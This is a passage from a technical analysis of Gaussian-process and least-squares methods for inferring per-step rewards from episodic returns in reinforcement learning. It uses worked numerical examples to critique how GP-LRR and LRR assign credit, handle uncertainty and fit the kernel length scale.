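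Efroni and colleagues bound the error in the estimate for rewards between 0 and 1. If e is the vector of errors in the n rewards and λ is set to the episode length T, then with high probability eᵀ(XᵀX + λI)e is at most of order nT, up to logarithmic factors. The matrix XᵀX + λI gives more weight to errors in combinations of rewards that the episodes have measured often. If two state-action pairs always occur equally often in an episode, the weight on the error in the sum of their rewards grows as episodes accumulate, which tightens the bound on that error. The weight on the error in their difference stays at λ, so its bound does not tighten.

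The same matrix can guide exploration. Before each episode, their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the estimated rewards, with covariance proportional to (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, and follows the policy that is optimal for the perturbed rewards. This form of Thompson sampling leads the agent to try pairs whose rewards are still uncertain. The noise covariance has the same form as the exact posterior covariance, but is scaled up for the proof.

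Performance here means regret, the total reward lost over m episodes compared with always following the best policy. If the agent already knows how actions change the state, Thompson sampling has regret of order at most n^(3/2) T√m. An alternative that assumes the most favourable plausible rewards improves this bound to nT√m, but before every episode it must solve an optimisation problem that is computationally hard in general. If the agent instead sees a reward after every step, the best achievable order is T√(nm), even when it must also learn how actions change the state. The nT√m bound for trajectory feedback is larger than this by a factor of √n, or about 17 for 294 pairs. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could narrow the gap.

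*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends least squares to large state spaces and a fixed set of recorded episodes. Its method, PARTED, fits a separate, very wide neural network to the rewards at each time step. Networks this wide behave approximately like kernel regression, and the similarity of two episodes is a single sum comparing step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2, and so on. InferGP's double sum compares every step of one episode with every step of the other, so it can link similar moments at different times, such as steps 3 and 7. PARTED omits those links so that the reward function can change during an episode.

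PARTED also subtracts a penalty from its value estimates where the inferred rewards are uncertain. The penalty is proportional to the posterior standard deviation of that step's reward under a Gaussian-process model with the same features. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Xu and colleagues prove that the policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of dT³/√m. The corresponding bound when per-step rewards are observed is dT²/√m. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, the extra factor of T means that the same guarantee requires T² times as many episodes. The proof assumes that the data vary enough to separate every feature at every time step, which fails if two features always occur together.

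### Choosing the length scale

The kernel's length scale ℓ determines which steps count as similar. Suppose a and a′ in the two-episode example are 0.46 apart and all other distances are 4. With an RBF kernel and ℓ = 1, the correlation between a and a′ is 0.9 and the other correlations are practically zero, as before. The table shows the effect of other length scales when each return also has noise variance 0.1.

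| ℓ | a | b | a′ | c | Log likelihood of the returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.53 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.55 | −0.50 | −3.65 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.33 | −10.27 |

When ℓ is too short, no step resembles any other, and the model divides each episode's return equally among its steps. This is the trivial solution, and it fits the returns exactly except for a little shrinkage. When ℓ is too long, all four steps look alike and get about half a point each. The model attributes most of the difference between the returns to noise and predicts totals of 1.15 and 0.82 instead of 2 and 0. Without a noise term, it would have to match both returns exactly, which would require weights of about 50 and −50 that almost cancel.

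A length scale that is too long also gives credit to steps that were only near a success. Suppose the model has a prior mean of zero and has learned that reaching a goal earns 6. For an untried pair at distance 2 from the goal, it predicts 0.81 if ℓ is 1 and 5.3 if ℓ is 4. If the reward comes only at the goal, an agent trained on the second prediction has little reason to take the last step.

The marginal likelihood of the returns can help to set ℓ. Its formula is the one given earlier for noisy rewards, with R, Dμ and D C Dᵀ + σ_R² I in place of y, μ and K_σ. In the example, it is about 750 times lower at ℓ = 20 than at ℓ = 1. It is slightly higher at ℓ = 0.1, the value that gives equal shares, than at ℓ = 1, because a longer length scale implies that similar episodes have similar returns, and these two don't. Two returns are too few to show that a length scale is too short.

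More data don't guarantee a good split either. Law, Sejdinovic and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Variational Learning on Aggregate Outputs with Gaussian Processes*, where they estimated malaria rates for single square kilometres from the case counts of whole districts and learned all the kernel parameters from those counts. Several models predicted the counts of new districts well, but some of them could produce maps that were too smooth. One version consistently found higher rates along rivers, a known risk factor. Law and colleagues warn that a model can predict district totals well by using location alone and ignoring the other local information. A reward model that predicts returns accurately may likewise have the per-step rewards wrong.

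### The cost of exact conditioning

InferGP uses Cholesky factorisation to split the m × m covariance matrix of the returns into two triangular matrices. This takes on the order of m³ operations, which Azizsoltani and colleagues give as the method's complexity. They add that this may not be a major concern for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset.

With long episodes, filling the matrix takes more computation than factorising it. The covariance between the returns of two T-step episodes is a sum of T² kernel values, so the whole matrix requires about N² kernel values. For a hundred episodes of a thousand steps, the factorisation takes about a million operations, but the covariance between all the steps has ten billion entries, which would take 80 gigabytes to store in double precision. A program can avoid most of this memory use by summing kernel values as it computes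 them and keeping only C Dᵀ, which has ten million entries, but it still has to compute the kernel values.

For episodes of equal length T, m³ exceeds N² only when the number of episodes m is greater than T². With thousand-step episodes, this requires more than a million episodes, but the hospital data already meets the condition m³ > N² because its records are short, with 210,494 hourly events across 5,928 visits. Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe the cost as cubic in the size of the dataset, with quadratic memory, and their timings for InferGP are consistent with cubic growth.

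This computation is hard to sustain online, where the agent keeps collecting episodes as it learns. After a thousand episodes of a thousand steps each, adding another requires computing the covariance between its thousand steps and the million earlier ones, which takes a billion kernel values. Each new return also changes the estimated rewards of similar steps in earlier episodes. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms train repeatedly on stored experience, so they would have to keep recalculating the stored rewards.

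InferGP's posterior can be updated online, although Sanz Ausin and colleagues conclude that the method can only work offline because it conditions on the entire dataset. Zhang, Tsuchida and Ong (2022), in *Gaussian Process Bandits with Aggregated Feedback*, use the same posterior for averages of several rewards, and they extend the Cholesky factor after each observation instead of recomputing it. All the updates together take the same order of time as one factorisation at the end. The posterior also covers pairs the agent has not yet visited, since the formula needs only their covariances with the stored steps. But each update takes more computation than the last, which rules out long online runs. InferNet, the neural network that Sanz Ausin and colleagues propose instead, is trained by independent-reward regression, and each training step uses a fixed number of episodes however many the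 agent has stored.

### What sparse approximations could change

A sparse Gaussian process describes the reward function by its values at M chosen inputs, called inducing points. The user picks M, and *A Tutorial on Sparse Gaussian Processes and Variational Inference* (2020) explains how M controls memory use and computing time.

Materials scientists needed this approach because their data are also sums. Exact inference is manageable for several thousand inputs, according to *First principles interatomic potential for tungsten based on Gaussian process regression* (2014), but sums of many function values quickly exceed that limit. *Gaussian Approximation Potential* (2010) calls the sparse version "crucial" for a tractable method. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016) points out that redundant inputs can't be deleted, because every part contributes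 to an observed total. Likewise, even if half the steps in an episode are near-duplicates, the return includes their rewards, so the model can't simply drop them.

In the simplest sparse version, the rewards u at the inducing points determine the whole reward function. Let k(x) be the vector of covariances between a state-action pair x and the inducing points, and let K_u be the covariance matrix of the inducing points themselves. With zero prior mean, the reward of x is k(x)ᵀK_u⁻¹u, and the return of an episode is

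R = [k(x₁) + … + k(x_T)]ᵀ K_u⁻¹ u + noise

This is a linear regression with M unknowns. The sum in brackets is a soft visit count that measures how often and how closely the episode passed each inducing point. The method can then use the form of least squares that needs less computation, with inducing points in place of discrete pairs. For a million steps and 500 inducing points, it needs 500 million kernel values instead of a trillion. The computation needed to predict a new reward then depends on the number of inducing points, not the amount of data, as *Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2015) notes for atomic energies.

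Variational versions, which *Sparse Gaussian Neural Processes* (2025) reviews, fit a Gaussian distribution over u by gradient steps on small batches of data. Law and colleagues trained their malaria model this way on batches of districts. The full dataset had 957 districts and 1,044,683 one-kilometre squares, with up to 6,667 squares per district, so the groups were as large as long episodes. They also tested the method on artificial data with known individual rates. Given 100 to 350 group totals, each covering about 150 individuals, it recovered these rates better than a neural network did.

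However, the approximation can make the uncertainty estimates less reliable. In the artificial test, one of Law and colleagues' two variational versions gave poorly calibrated posterior ranges, which they attribute to an extra approximation for count data that Gaussian returns would not require. In the simplest sparse version, the variance falls towards zero far from the inducing points, where it should be largest.

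An online agent would run into this fault regularly because, unlike a model trained on a fixed map of a country, it reaches new states and actions as its policy improves. Inducing points chosen from a robot's early falls may be far from the states and actions it visits once it can run, so a sparse InferGP would have to add or move them throughout training.

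## The leave-one-out likelihood over a whole trajectory

Exact conditioning takes a growing amount of computation online because the kernel has to compare every new episode with all the earlier ones. GP-LRR avoids this by using the kernel only within a trajectory. It computes a separate covariance matrix for each trajectory, uses it in one round of neural network training, and discards it. The agent receives only the network's output, so the kernel can help the agent only by changing how the network learns.

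Xiao and Yu's equations imply that, in simple cases, the kernel gives similar steps less credit. This differs from their own description, which says that the kernel pools the errors of similar steps.

### A target for every step

GP-LRR uses the Gaussian-process model described earlier, with a neural network μ_θ(s, a) as its mean function. Over one trajectory of T steps, the noisy rewards have mean vector μ and covariance K_σ.

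If the agent could observe these rewards, it could train the model by maximising their marginal likelihood. Since it sees only the return R, Xiao and Yu construct a substitute for each reward, the leave-one-out target:

r̃ᵢ = R − (the sum of μ_θ over all the other steps)

Suppose the network predicts rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for the three-step episode with return 6. The target for step 1 is 6 − 2 − 0 = 4, and the targets for steps 2 and 3 are 5 and 3. Each target is what that step's reward would have to be if the other two predictions were correct.

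The method then treats the vector of targets as if it were a set of noisy observed rewards. It minimises

L = ½ (r̃ − μ)ᵀ K_σ⁻¹ (r̃ − μ) + ½ log det K_σ + constant

Xiao and Yu call this a pseudo-likelihood. The targets depend on the network's predictions, but the training step holds them constant, so the gradient with respect to θ comes only from μ.

GP-LRR's leave-one-out likelihood leaves out a prediction, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard way to choose a Gaussian process's kernel parameters, leaves out an observed value. Cross-validation hides one observed value, predicts it from the rest and measures the error, so it needs an observed value at every input. If the agent had observed rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, with zero prior mean and correlation 0.8 between the first two, cross-validation would predict 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for step 1, an error of 0.9. The errors at steps 2 and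 3 would be 0 and 1. GP-LRR has only one observation, the return, and uses it in every target.

### Training the network and the agent

The agent plays an episode and stores it in two buffers. One holds the whole trajectory with its return, for training the reward model. The other holds single transitions (state, action and next state) without any reward, for training the policy.

To update the reward model, the program draws a few stored trajectories. For each one, it computes the network's predictions, the kernel matrix and the targets, then solves a linear system to get K_σ⁻¹(r̃ − μ). It averages the loss over the trajectories and takes G gradient steps jointly on the network weights, length scale, signal variance and noise variance. In their experiments, Xiao and Yu run this update every 100 environment steps with four trajectories.

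The policy comes from Soft Actor-Critic, which trains networks called critics to estimate action values and another network, the actor, to choose actions. It also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration. For a transition from s to s′ under action a, the critics learn towards

μ_θ(s, a) + γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy π in the next state, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the bonus. The program computes μ_θ(s, a) afresh each time it draws a transition, so the agent never trains on an outdated reward estimate.

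Ordinary Gaussian-process regression would add the correction k(x)ᵀK_σ⁻¹(r̃ − μ) to the mean, where k(x) holds the covariances between the new pair x and the observed pairs. GP-LRR doesn't compute this correction for the agent or pass on the posterior variance.

### The cost of one matrix per trajectory

Factorising a T × T matrix takes on the order of T³ operations, so an update with M trajectories takes about MT³. For a thousand-step episode, Cholesky factorisation needs about 330 million operations, and the matrix takes 8 megabytes in double precision. Updating every 100 steps with four trajectories means 40,000 factorisations per million environment steps, or G times as many if the program factorises again whenever the kernel parameters change. A graphics card can handle this load. With ten-thousand-step episodes, each factorisation would take a thousand times as many operations.

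GP-LRR leaves out the covariances between different trajectories, so its update time, unlike InferGP's, doesn't depend on how many episodes the agent has stored. In the earlier example with two episodes, those covariances let one return change how the model split the other.

### Earlier use of Gaussian processes for the same problem

*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* introduced InferGP in 2019. InferGP puts a Gaussian-process prior on the unseen per-step rewards, infers them from the returns, and trains policies on the inferred rewards. This is reward redistribution as Xiao and Yu define it, but they describe GP-LRR, published in March 2026, as the first work, to the best of their knowledge, to use Gaussian processes for reward redistribution.

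Their reference list does not include InferGP. Both papers cite Engel, Mannor and Meir's 2005 work on Gaussian processes for value functions, and both present reward inference as the gap in such work. The 2019 InferGP paper doesn't use the term "reward redistribution", which may be why a search could miss it.

GP-LRR differs from InferGP in substance. It has a neural mean function, learns the kernel parameters by gradient descent, and trains alongside an agent that is still collecting experience. It also replaces the return with T constructed targets, whereas InferGP conditions on the return itself.

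### Squared error as a special case

Xiao and Yu's proof that their objective includes independent-reward regression, mentioned earlier, takes K to be the identity matrix and the noise to be zero. The part of the loss that depends on the network is then

½ [(r̃₁ − μ₁)² + … + (r̃_T − μ_T)²] = (T/2) δ²

which is the squared return error times a constant for episodes of a given length.

The result concerns the value of the loss, but training uses its gradient. Differentiating (T/2)δ² with respect to one prediction gives −Tδ. Holding the targets constant, as the algorithm does, gives −δ. Each gradient is the same for every prediction in an episode, so the two have the same direction, but the first is a thousand times larger in a thousand-step episode. The difference also matters when episodes vary in length, as in Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls. For the same return error, the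 objective in the proof gives a thousand-step episode ten times the weight of a hundred-step one, and the gradient with constant targets does not add this weight.

The update has the same direction as in ordinary regression whenever all the rows of K_σ have the same sum, not only when K_σ is the identity matrix. If every pair of steps has correlation 0.5, for example, the rewards are strongly correlated, but the kernel still gives every step the same share of the update.

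### One error copied to every step

Xiao and Yu's proposition on gradient flow describes what happens with other kernels. Let eᵢ = r̃ᵢ − μᵢ be the leave-one-out error of step i, and let pᵢⱼ be the entries of the precision matrix K_σ⁻¹. Gradient descent pushes the prediction for step i in proportion to

pᵢ₁e₁ + pᵢ₂e₂ + … + pᵢ_T e_T

Xiao and Yu interpret the precision matrix as a credit assignment network. If the matrix is the identity, each prediction depends only on its own error. They argue that when steps are correlated, each prediction also depends on the errors at similar steps, so an error late in the episode can be used to correct a reward estimate near the start.

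But there are no separate errors to pool. Subtracting μᵢ from its target completes the sum of predictions:

eᵢ = R − (the sum of the other predictions) − μᵢ = δ

In the example with predictions 1, 2 and 0, the targets are 4, 5 and 3, and the error is 3 at every step. The precision matrix therefore multiplies a vector of T identical numbers, and the push on step i is δwᵢ, where

w = K_σ⁻¹ 1

is the vector of precision weights and 1 is a vector of ones. Ordinary regression already carries information from late steps to early ones, because δ includes every prediction in the episode. The kernel only changes the weights by which the method multiplies this one error.

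Xiao and Yu do not mention this identity, although an equation in the earlier paper comes close to it. In LRR, the version without a Gaussian process, Xiao and Jiao give each step its own Gaussian and draw the other steps' rewards at random when they compute a target. They write the target as the return error plus the step's own mean, minus noise. The errors therefore differ between steps only because of this noise. If every step has a standard deviation of 1, each error in a thousand-step episode contains noise with a standard deviation of about 32, nearly all of it common to every step. The errors of two steps typically differ by about 1.4, and that difference is not evidence about which step mattered.

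### Less weight for similar steps

The precision weights often have the opposite order to the shares under exact conditioning. In the three-step episode, where steps 1 and 2 have correlation 0.8 and there is no noise, the precision matrix is

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Row sum (precision weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Step 2 | −2.22 | 2.78 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

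The entry linking the two similar steps is negative, so the error of one reduces the update to the other. If the reward model is a lookup table that starts at zero, the kernel is fixed, and the targets are recomputed after every small gradient step, training ends with rewards of (1.58, 1.58, 2.84). Exact conditioning gives (2.35, 2.35, 1.30), and ordinary regression gives (2, 2, 2).

These weights would make sense for three separate measurements, but in GP-LRR all three errors are the same number, so the error at step 3 repeats the other two as exactly as they repeat each other. When measurements are separate, two correlated ones partly repeat each other, so a good estimate counts each of them less than an unrelated one. For example, given an error of δ at step 2, the kernel predicts an error of 0.8δ at step 1, and only the remaining 0.2δ is new information.

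The effect becomes stranger when steps follow each other closely. Take three steps at equal distances along a smooth path, with an RBF kernel that gives neighbours a correlation of 0.9. The kernel then gives the two outer steps a correlation of 0.66. The weights depend heavily on the noise variance:

| Noise variance (signal variance = 1) | Weight of each outer step | Weight of the middle step |
|---|---|---|
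| 0 | 2.77 | −3.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With little noise, the middle step has a negative weight, so a better return than expected lowers its estimated reward. A lookup table trained without noise on a return of 6 would end up with rewards of 10.7, −15.4 and 10.7 for the three steps. The steps are nearly alike, and exact conditioning gives them 1.94, 2.12 and 1.94. An objective based on similar steps earning similar rewards can therefore give them very different rewards.

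Giving more weight to unusual steps can also help. In the earlier ten-step episode with return 10, nine steps are practically identical and the tenth is different. The precision weights are about 1/9 for each of the nine and 1 for the tenth. With GP-LRR, a lookup table would therefore assign about 0.56 to each corridor step and 5 to the tenth step, whereas exact conditioning assigns 1.10 and 0.12. GP-LRR's split is better if the agent earned the return by finding the key at the tenth step, but worse if that step was a harmless stumble, and the kernel contains no information about which happened.

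### If gradients flowed through the targets

The choice to hold the targets constant matters more than it may seem. Without it, both r̃ᵢ and μᵢ would change with the network, but their difference would always equal δ. The part of the loss that depends on the network would then be exactly

½ W δ², where W = w₁ + … + w_T

The gradient of this likelihood pushes every prediction in the trajectory by the same amount, as in ordinary regression. The kernel would not affect how credit is divided among the steps, only how much weight the trajectory gets as a whole.

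For a thousand steps with unit variance and no noise, that weight, W, is 1,000 if the steps are uncorrelated but only about 2 if every pair has correlation 0.5. W is roughly a count of distinct steps, so a robot that tries many different movements would influence the reward model far more than one that repeats the same movement for a whole episode.

The correct likelihood of the return leads to a similar result. Under GP-LRR's own model, the return is Gaussian, its mean is the sum of the predictions, and its variance v is the sum of all the entries of K_σ. The negative log likelihood is therefore

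δ² / (2v) + ½ log v + constant

For the network, this is again ordinary regression, with each trajectory weighted by 1/v. Maximising the likelihood of the return would not divide credit by similarity either. Exact conditioning divides credit afterwards, when the posterior mean adds δ × (row sum of K)/v to each step's prediction. GP-LRR leaves out this correction.

The pseudo-likelihood and the true likelihood differ because they assume different covariances for the targets. Under the model, every leave-one-out error equals the total deviation of the rewards from their means, so the errors have variance v and correlation 1 with each other, whether or not the steps are similar. The pseudo-likelihood instead uses K_σ, which would be right for T separately observed rewards. It also counts one return as many observations. When all the rows of K_σ have the same sum, W = T²/v, so for a thousand-step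 episode δ² has a million times as much weight in the pseudo-likelihood as in the likelihood of the return.

### What changes when the mean is a network

The lookup table isolates the effect of the weights, but GP-LRR uses a neural network in its experiments, and a network already links its predictions for similar steps. Let G be the matrix of inner products gᵢ·gⱼ between the gradients of the predictions, which measures these links. A small update of size η changes the predictions by approximately

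ηδGw under GP-LRR, and in proportion to δG1 under squared error

If the network's smoothness matches the kernel, so that G = K, and there is no noise, GP-LRR changes the predictions by ηδKK⁻¹1, which is ηδ for every step. The precision weights exactly cancel the network's tendency to change its predictions more for groups of similar steps. Squared error lacks these weights, so the changes are proportional to K1, the row sums of the kernel matrix, which are also the shares under exact conditioning.

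For the three-step episode, training from zero with a fixed kernel gives these final splits:

| Training rule | Lookup table | Linear model with G = K |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (2, 2, 2) | (2.35, 2.35, 1.30) |
| GP-LRR, targets held constant | (1.58, 1.58, 2.84) | (2, 2, 2) |
| GP-LRR, gradients through the targets | (2, 2, 2) | (2.35, 2.35, 1.30) |

A Gaussian-process objective thus splits the return equally across steps, which is the standard trivial solution, while plain regression with the same smooth model reproduces the exact posterior mean. IRCR's results showed that an equal split can still lead to good learning across many episodes, but computing that split doesn't require a kernel.

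The kernel can also have no effect in the case where correlation is most useful. In the earlier two-episode example, a and a′ are nearly the same pair but occur in different episodes, with returns of 2 and 0. The steps within each episode are uncorrelated, so both kernel matrices are identity matrices and all the precision weights equal 1. With a lookup table, GP-LRR splits each return equally, giving 1, 1, 0 and 0. With a smooth model in which the inner product between a and a′ is 0.9, it finds the better split, in which b gets 1.25 and c gets −0.56. Ordinary regression with that model finds the same split, because the link between a and a′ comes from the model rather than the kernel.

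Real networks match a kernel only loosely, and their inner products change during training, so these results describe a tendency. They also depend on the network being about as smooth as the kernel. If the kernel has a very short length scale, K is close to the identity matrix and GP-LRR behaves like ordinary regression. If the network links similar steps much more strongly than the kernel does, it still partly favours them. In the special case G = K², the update has the same direction as exact conditioning.

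### Conditions under which errors could pool

Several changes would bring GP-LRR closer to Xiao and Yu's account of it. The simplest is to increase the noise variance σ_ε², because the algorithm already adjusts it. As σ_ε² grows, K_σ becomes nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the precision weights become equal. In the three-step episode with noise variance 1, a linear model with G = K changes its predictions in proportion to 0.64, 0.64 and 0.50. The exact posterior ranks the steps in the same order, but with a larger gap. In the limit of large noise, the update direction is exactly that of squared error, so increasing the noise helps by removing the kernel's influence.

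The case for using the precision matrix would be stronger if the errors really differed between steps. Suppose the agent received a separate score for each of two similar steps, and the errors were 3 and 1. With correlation 0.8, noise variance 0.5 and G = K, one update changes the two predictions in proportion to 1.85 and 1.28. The prediction with the larger error changes more, and some of the evidence from each step reaches the other. Xiao and Yu describe this pooling, which is how Gaussian-process regression normally smooths noisy observations. Scoring each segment of a trajectory, as in the bagged setting of Tang and colleagues, would give errors that differ between segments, but a single episodic return does not.

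Taking several gradient steps on the same targets does make the errors differ, but only because the network has changed its predictions by different amounts. Xiao and Yu's pseudo-code computes the targets once and then takes all G steps. These steps use no new evidence, and the stale targets can cause overshooting. If all three predictions start at 0 and the return is 6, every target is 6, and a network that fitted the targets perfectly would predict a total of 18. The next targets would each be −6, and the ones after that 18, so the predictions would swing more and more widely. When all the predictions move together, the total converges only if each round of G steps covers less than 2/T of the distance to the targets, which is 0.2% for a thousand-step episode.

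The agent could also receive the posterior mean instead of the network's output alone. The program would have to condition on the return rather than the copied targets for the posterior to divide the return among steps according to their similarity. Conditioning on the targets would add δ(1 − σ_ε²wᵢ) to step i. Without noise, it would add δ to every step, and the new total would differ from the return by (T − 1)δ. Conditioning on the return within one trajectory would take little computation, because v is a single number, so no matrix needs inverting, and GP-LRR already computes the T² kernel values required.

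A more favourable reading is that the precision weights help the network learn at a more even rate. A smooth network learns quickly about the kinds of steps that fill most of an episode and slowly about rare ones, and the weights counteract this. This could improve the agent's learning even though it does not pool errors or assign credit by similarity. Its strength depends on the fitted noise and length scale, and on implementation details such as the number of gradient steps between fresh targets. Xiao and Yu have released their code, so anyone could measure the effect directly by logging the leave-one-out errors and the precision weights during training.

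## What the uncertainty term does against trivial reward solutions

LRR and GP-LRR both estimate how uncertain the per-step rewards are, and both papers claim that this "robustly mitigates trivial solutions". The equations don't support the claim, because the uncertainty changes how strongly an episode affects training, but any two ways of splitting a return across steps have the same loss if their totals are the same.

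### LRR: a standard deviation for every step

In LRR, a neural network outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for the reward at each step. To compute a leave-one-out target, Xiao and Jiao subtract randomly sampled rewards for the other steps from the return. If eᵢ is the target minus μᵢ, the loss for step i is

log σᵢ + eᵢ² / (2σᵢ²)

and the loss for the episode is the average over its steps. The first term penalises a large σ, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with σ. The derivative with respect to σ is 1/σ − e²/σ³, which is zero at σ = |e|. For an error of 3, the loss is 4.50 at σ = 1, 1.60 at σ = 3 and 2.25 at σ = 9.

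Xiao and Jiao describe this balance as an implicit regulariser, but it regulates only σ. The model gives each reward its own Gaussian, so it has no covariance between steps. Only the shared network weights and the return error δ link the steps.

The best σ is also too large under the model's own assumptions. Without sampling noise, every error equals δ, so LRR sets every σ to |δ|. But if the rewards at T steps are independent with equal variance, their sum has standard deviation σ√T, and the exact likelihood of the return peaks at σ = |δ|/√T. For a return error of 100 in a thousand-step episode, the exact likelihood gives a σ of about 3.2, while LRR gives 100.

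Because of the sampling, eᵢ² is on average δ² plus the variances of all the other steps. Suppose the program holds the targets constant, as Xiao and Jiao do when they derive the gradients. If δ = 0 and every σ is 1, the errors in a thousand-step episode have a typical size of 32, so training raises each σ towards 32. The samples then vary more, the errors grow towards 1,000, and σ never converges.

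If gradients flow through the samples instead, as the pseudo-code seems to imply, the expected loss with equal σ is log σ + δ²/(2σ²) + (T − 1)/2. The noise adds only a constant, so the minimum is again at σ = |δ|. Raising any one mean lowers every error in the episode by the same amount, so all the means get the same gradient. In this version, σ sets the weight of the whole episode but doesn't affect how the episode's reward is divided.

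Xiao and Jiao also propose a skew-normal version, in which a third output lets the model treat positive and negative errors differently. For a given skewness, the best σ is still proportional to the size of the error, so the same problems remain.

### Larger errors, smaller updates

The gradient on a mean has size |e|/σ², where e is the error and σ is the standard deviation. Xiao and Jiao argue that a small σ encourages a precise fit where the model is already accurate, while a large σ prevents overfitting in noisy regions. But once σ matches the size of the error, the gradient has size 1/|e|, so an error of 10 gives 0.1 and an error of 100 gives 0.01. Under squared error, the larger error would instead give a gradient ten times larger.

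*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect in ordinary regression with the same loss. A network trained to fit a sine curve with almost no noise reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but still fit poorly after ten million with the Gaussian likelihood. Under that likelihood, the network first learned the easy parts of the curve, and σ shrank there. Those parts then dominated the gradient, while the rest had a large σ and almost no influence. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes the result as a model that attributes poor predictions to high variance instead of improving them.

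The same thing happened in a task closer to reinforcement learning, where the network predicted how an object would slide when an agent acted on it. The root mean squared error was 0.0192 with the Gaussian likelihood and 0.0068 with squared error. Seitzer and colleagues found that the data the Gaussian-likelihood model had effectively ignored were the most important cases, in which the physical interactions were not trivial. For a reward model, the counterpart would be an episode whose return is surprising because the agent has just discovered something useful.

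Their remedy is to multiply each data point's loss by σ^(2β) and treat that factor as a constant. With β = 1, the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error, and β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise. Its error on the sliding task was 0.0064.

If the targets are constant, σ can also misdirect credit within an episode. Ignoring sampling noise, suppose a lookup table has a pair A that occurs in two episodes, with return errors of 1 and 3, and a pair B that occurs only in the second. The best variances are the average squared errors, 5 for A and 9 for B. In the second episode, the push on A is 3/5 and the push on B is 3/9, so A receives 64% of the correction and B 36%. Exact conditioning with these variances would reverse those shares, because it assigns more of the error to the less certain reward.

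### GP-LRR: the noise variance

GP-LRR replaces the separate standard deviations with the covariance matrix K_σ. Since every leave-one-out error equals δ when the targets are fresh, the loss for a trajectory is

½ δ² W + ½ log det K_σ + constant

where W is the sum of the precision weights. For uncorrelated steps, the log-determinant is the sum of the log variances, so it plays the part of log σ in LRR. Correlation lowers it. In the three-step episode with unit variances, a correlation of 0.8 between steps 1 and 2 reduces the determinant from 1 to 0.36.

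Xiao and Yu derive the gradient with respect to the noise variance σ_ε². With equal errors it becomes

½ tr(K_σ⁻¹) − ½ δ² (w₁² + … + w_T²)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Training minimises the loss, so it moves σ_ε² against the gradient, and a positive term in the gradient pushes the noise down. The trace is positive and grows as the noise shrinks, so it pushes the noise down harder. Only the second term, which measures the misfit, pushes the noise up. Xiao and Yu also observe that the trace grows as the noise shrinks, but wrongly conclude that it "prevents the noise from vanishing".

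In the three-step episode with a noise variance of 0.1, the trace is 4.77 and the sum of squared weights is 1.38. If the return error is 3, the gradient is ½(4.77 − 12.42) = −3.83, so the noise variance rises and settles at about 6.9. If the return error is 1, the gradient is +1.69 and stays positive at every noise level, so the noise variance falls to zero, as the pseudo-code sets no lower limit.

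### GP-LRR: the length scale

Xiao and Yu also expect the likelihood to balance fit against smoothness when it sets the length scale ℓ. The gradient again has two parts:

½ tr(K_σ⁻¹ K′) − ½ δ² wᵀK′w

where K′ is the derivative of K with respect to ℓ. The first part comes from the log-determinant and favours a longer ℓ. In ordinary regression, the second part resists when similar inputs have different errors. In GP-LRR all the errors in an episode are equal, so there is nothing for a long length scale to fit badly.

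This example has three steps equally spaced on a line, an RBF kernel with lengthscale ℓ, unit signal variance and noise variance 0.1. As ℓ grows, the correlation between rewards at neighbouring steps rises from 0 to 1. The table compares GP-LRR's equal errors with the unequal errors that separate observations might produce.

| Correlation of neighbours | ½ log det K_σ | Fit term, errors (1, 1, 1) | Fit term, errors (1, 0, −1) |
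|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | −0.99 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | −1.58 | 0.49 | 7.17 |
| 1 | −1.74 | 0.48 | 10.00 |

The total loss is lowest at a moderate correlation when the errors vary. If the errors are all equal, both loss terms in the table keep falling as the correlation increases, so the best length scale is infinite for any size of δ.

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove a general version of this result. If noiseless data differ from the prior mean by the same constant at every point, the likelihood has no upper bound and the estimated length scale is infinite. Their proof covers Matérn kernels in any number of dimensions and the RBF kernel in one. Also estimating the signal variance doesn't prevent this, and neither does fitting a mean function that is a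 weighted sum of fixed functions. For noisy data, they give only numerical evidence. In a three-point example with a Matérn 3/2 kernel, the estimate became infinite once the noise was large enough, and less noise was needed when the data were closer to constant.

GP-LRR's residuals are constant data of this kind. Averaging over several trajectories doesn't change that, even if their return errors differ, because each trajectory has its own matrix and no covariance with the others. Repeated gradient steps on old targets make the residuals within a trajectory slightly unequal, which could slow or stop the growth of ℓ.

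In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) prove that when the signal and noise variances are both learnable, the fit term of the marginal likelihood has the same value at every optimum, −N/2 for N data points. They argue that the likelihood can then improve mainly through the log-determinant, by correlating the points as much as possible. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best signal variance itself depends on the length scale and the data. A length scale that suits the data badly needs a larger signal variance, which raises the log-determinant again. This is a good argument for ordinary regression, but it relies on data that vary. In the three-step example with equal errors, a longer ℓ reduces the signal variance needed, which lowers the log-determinant further.

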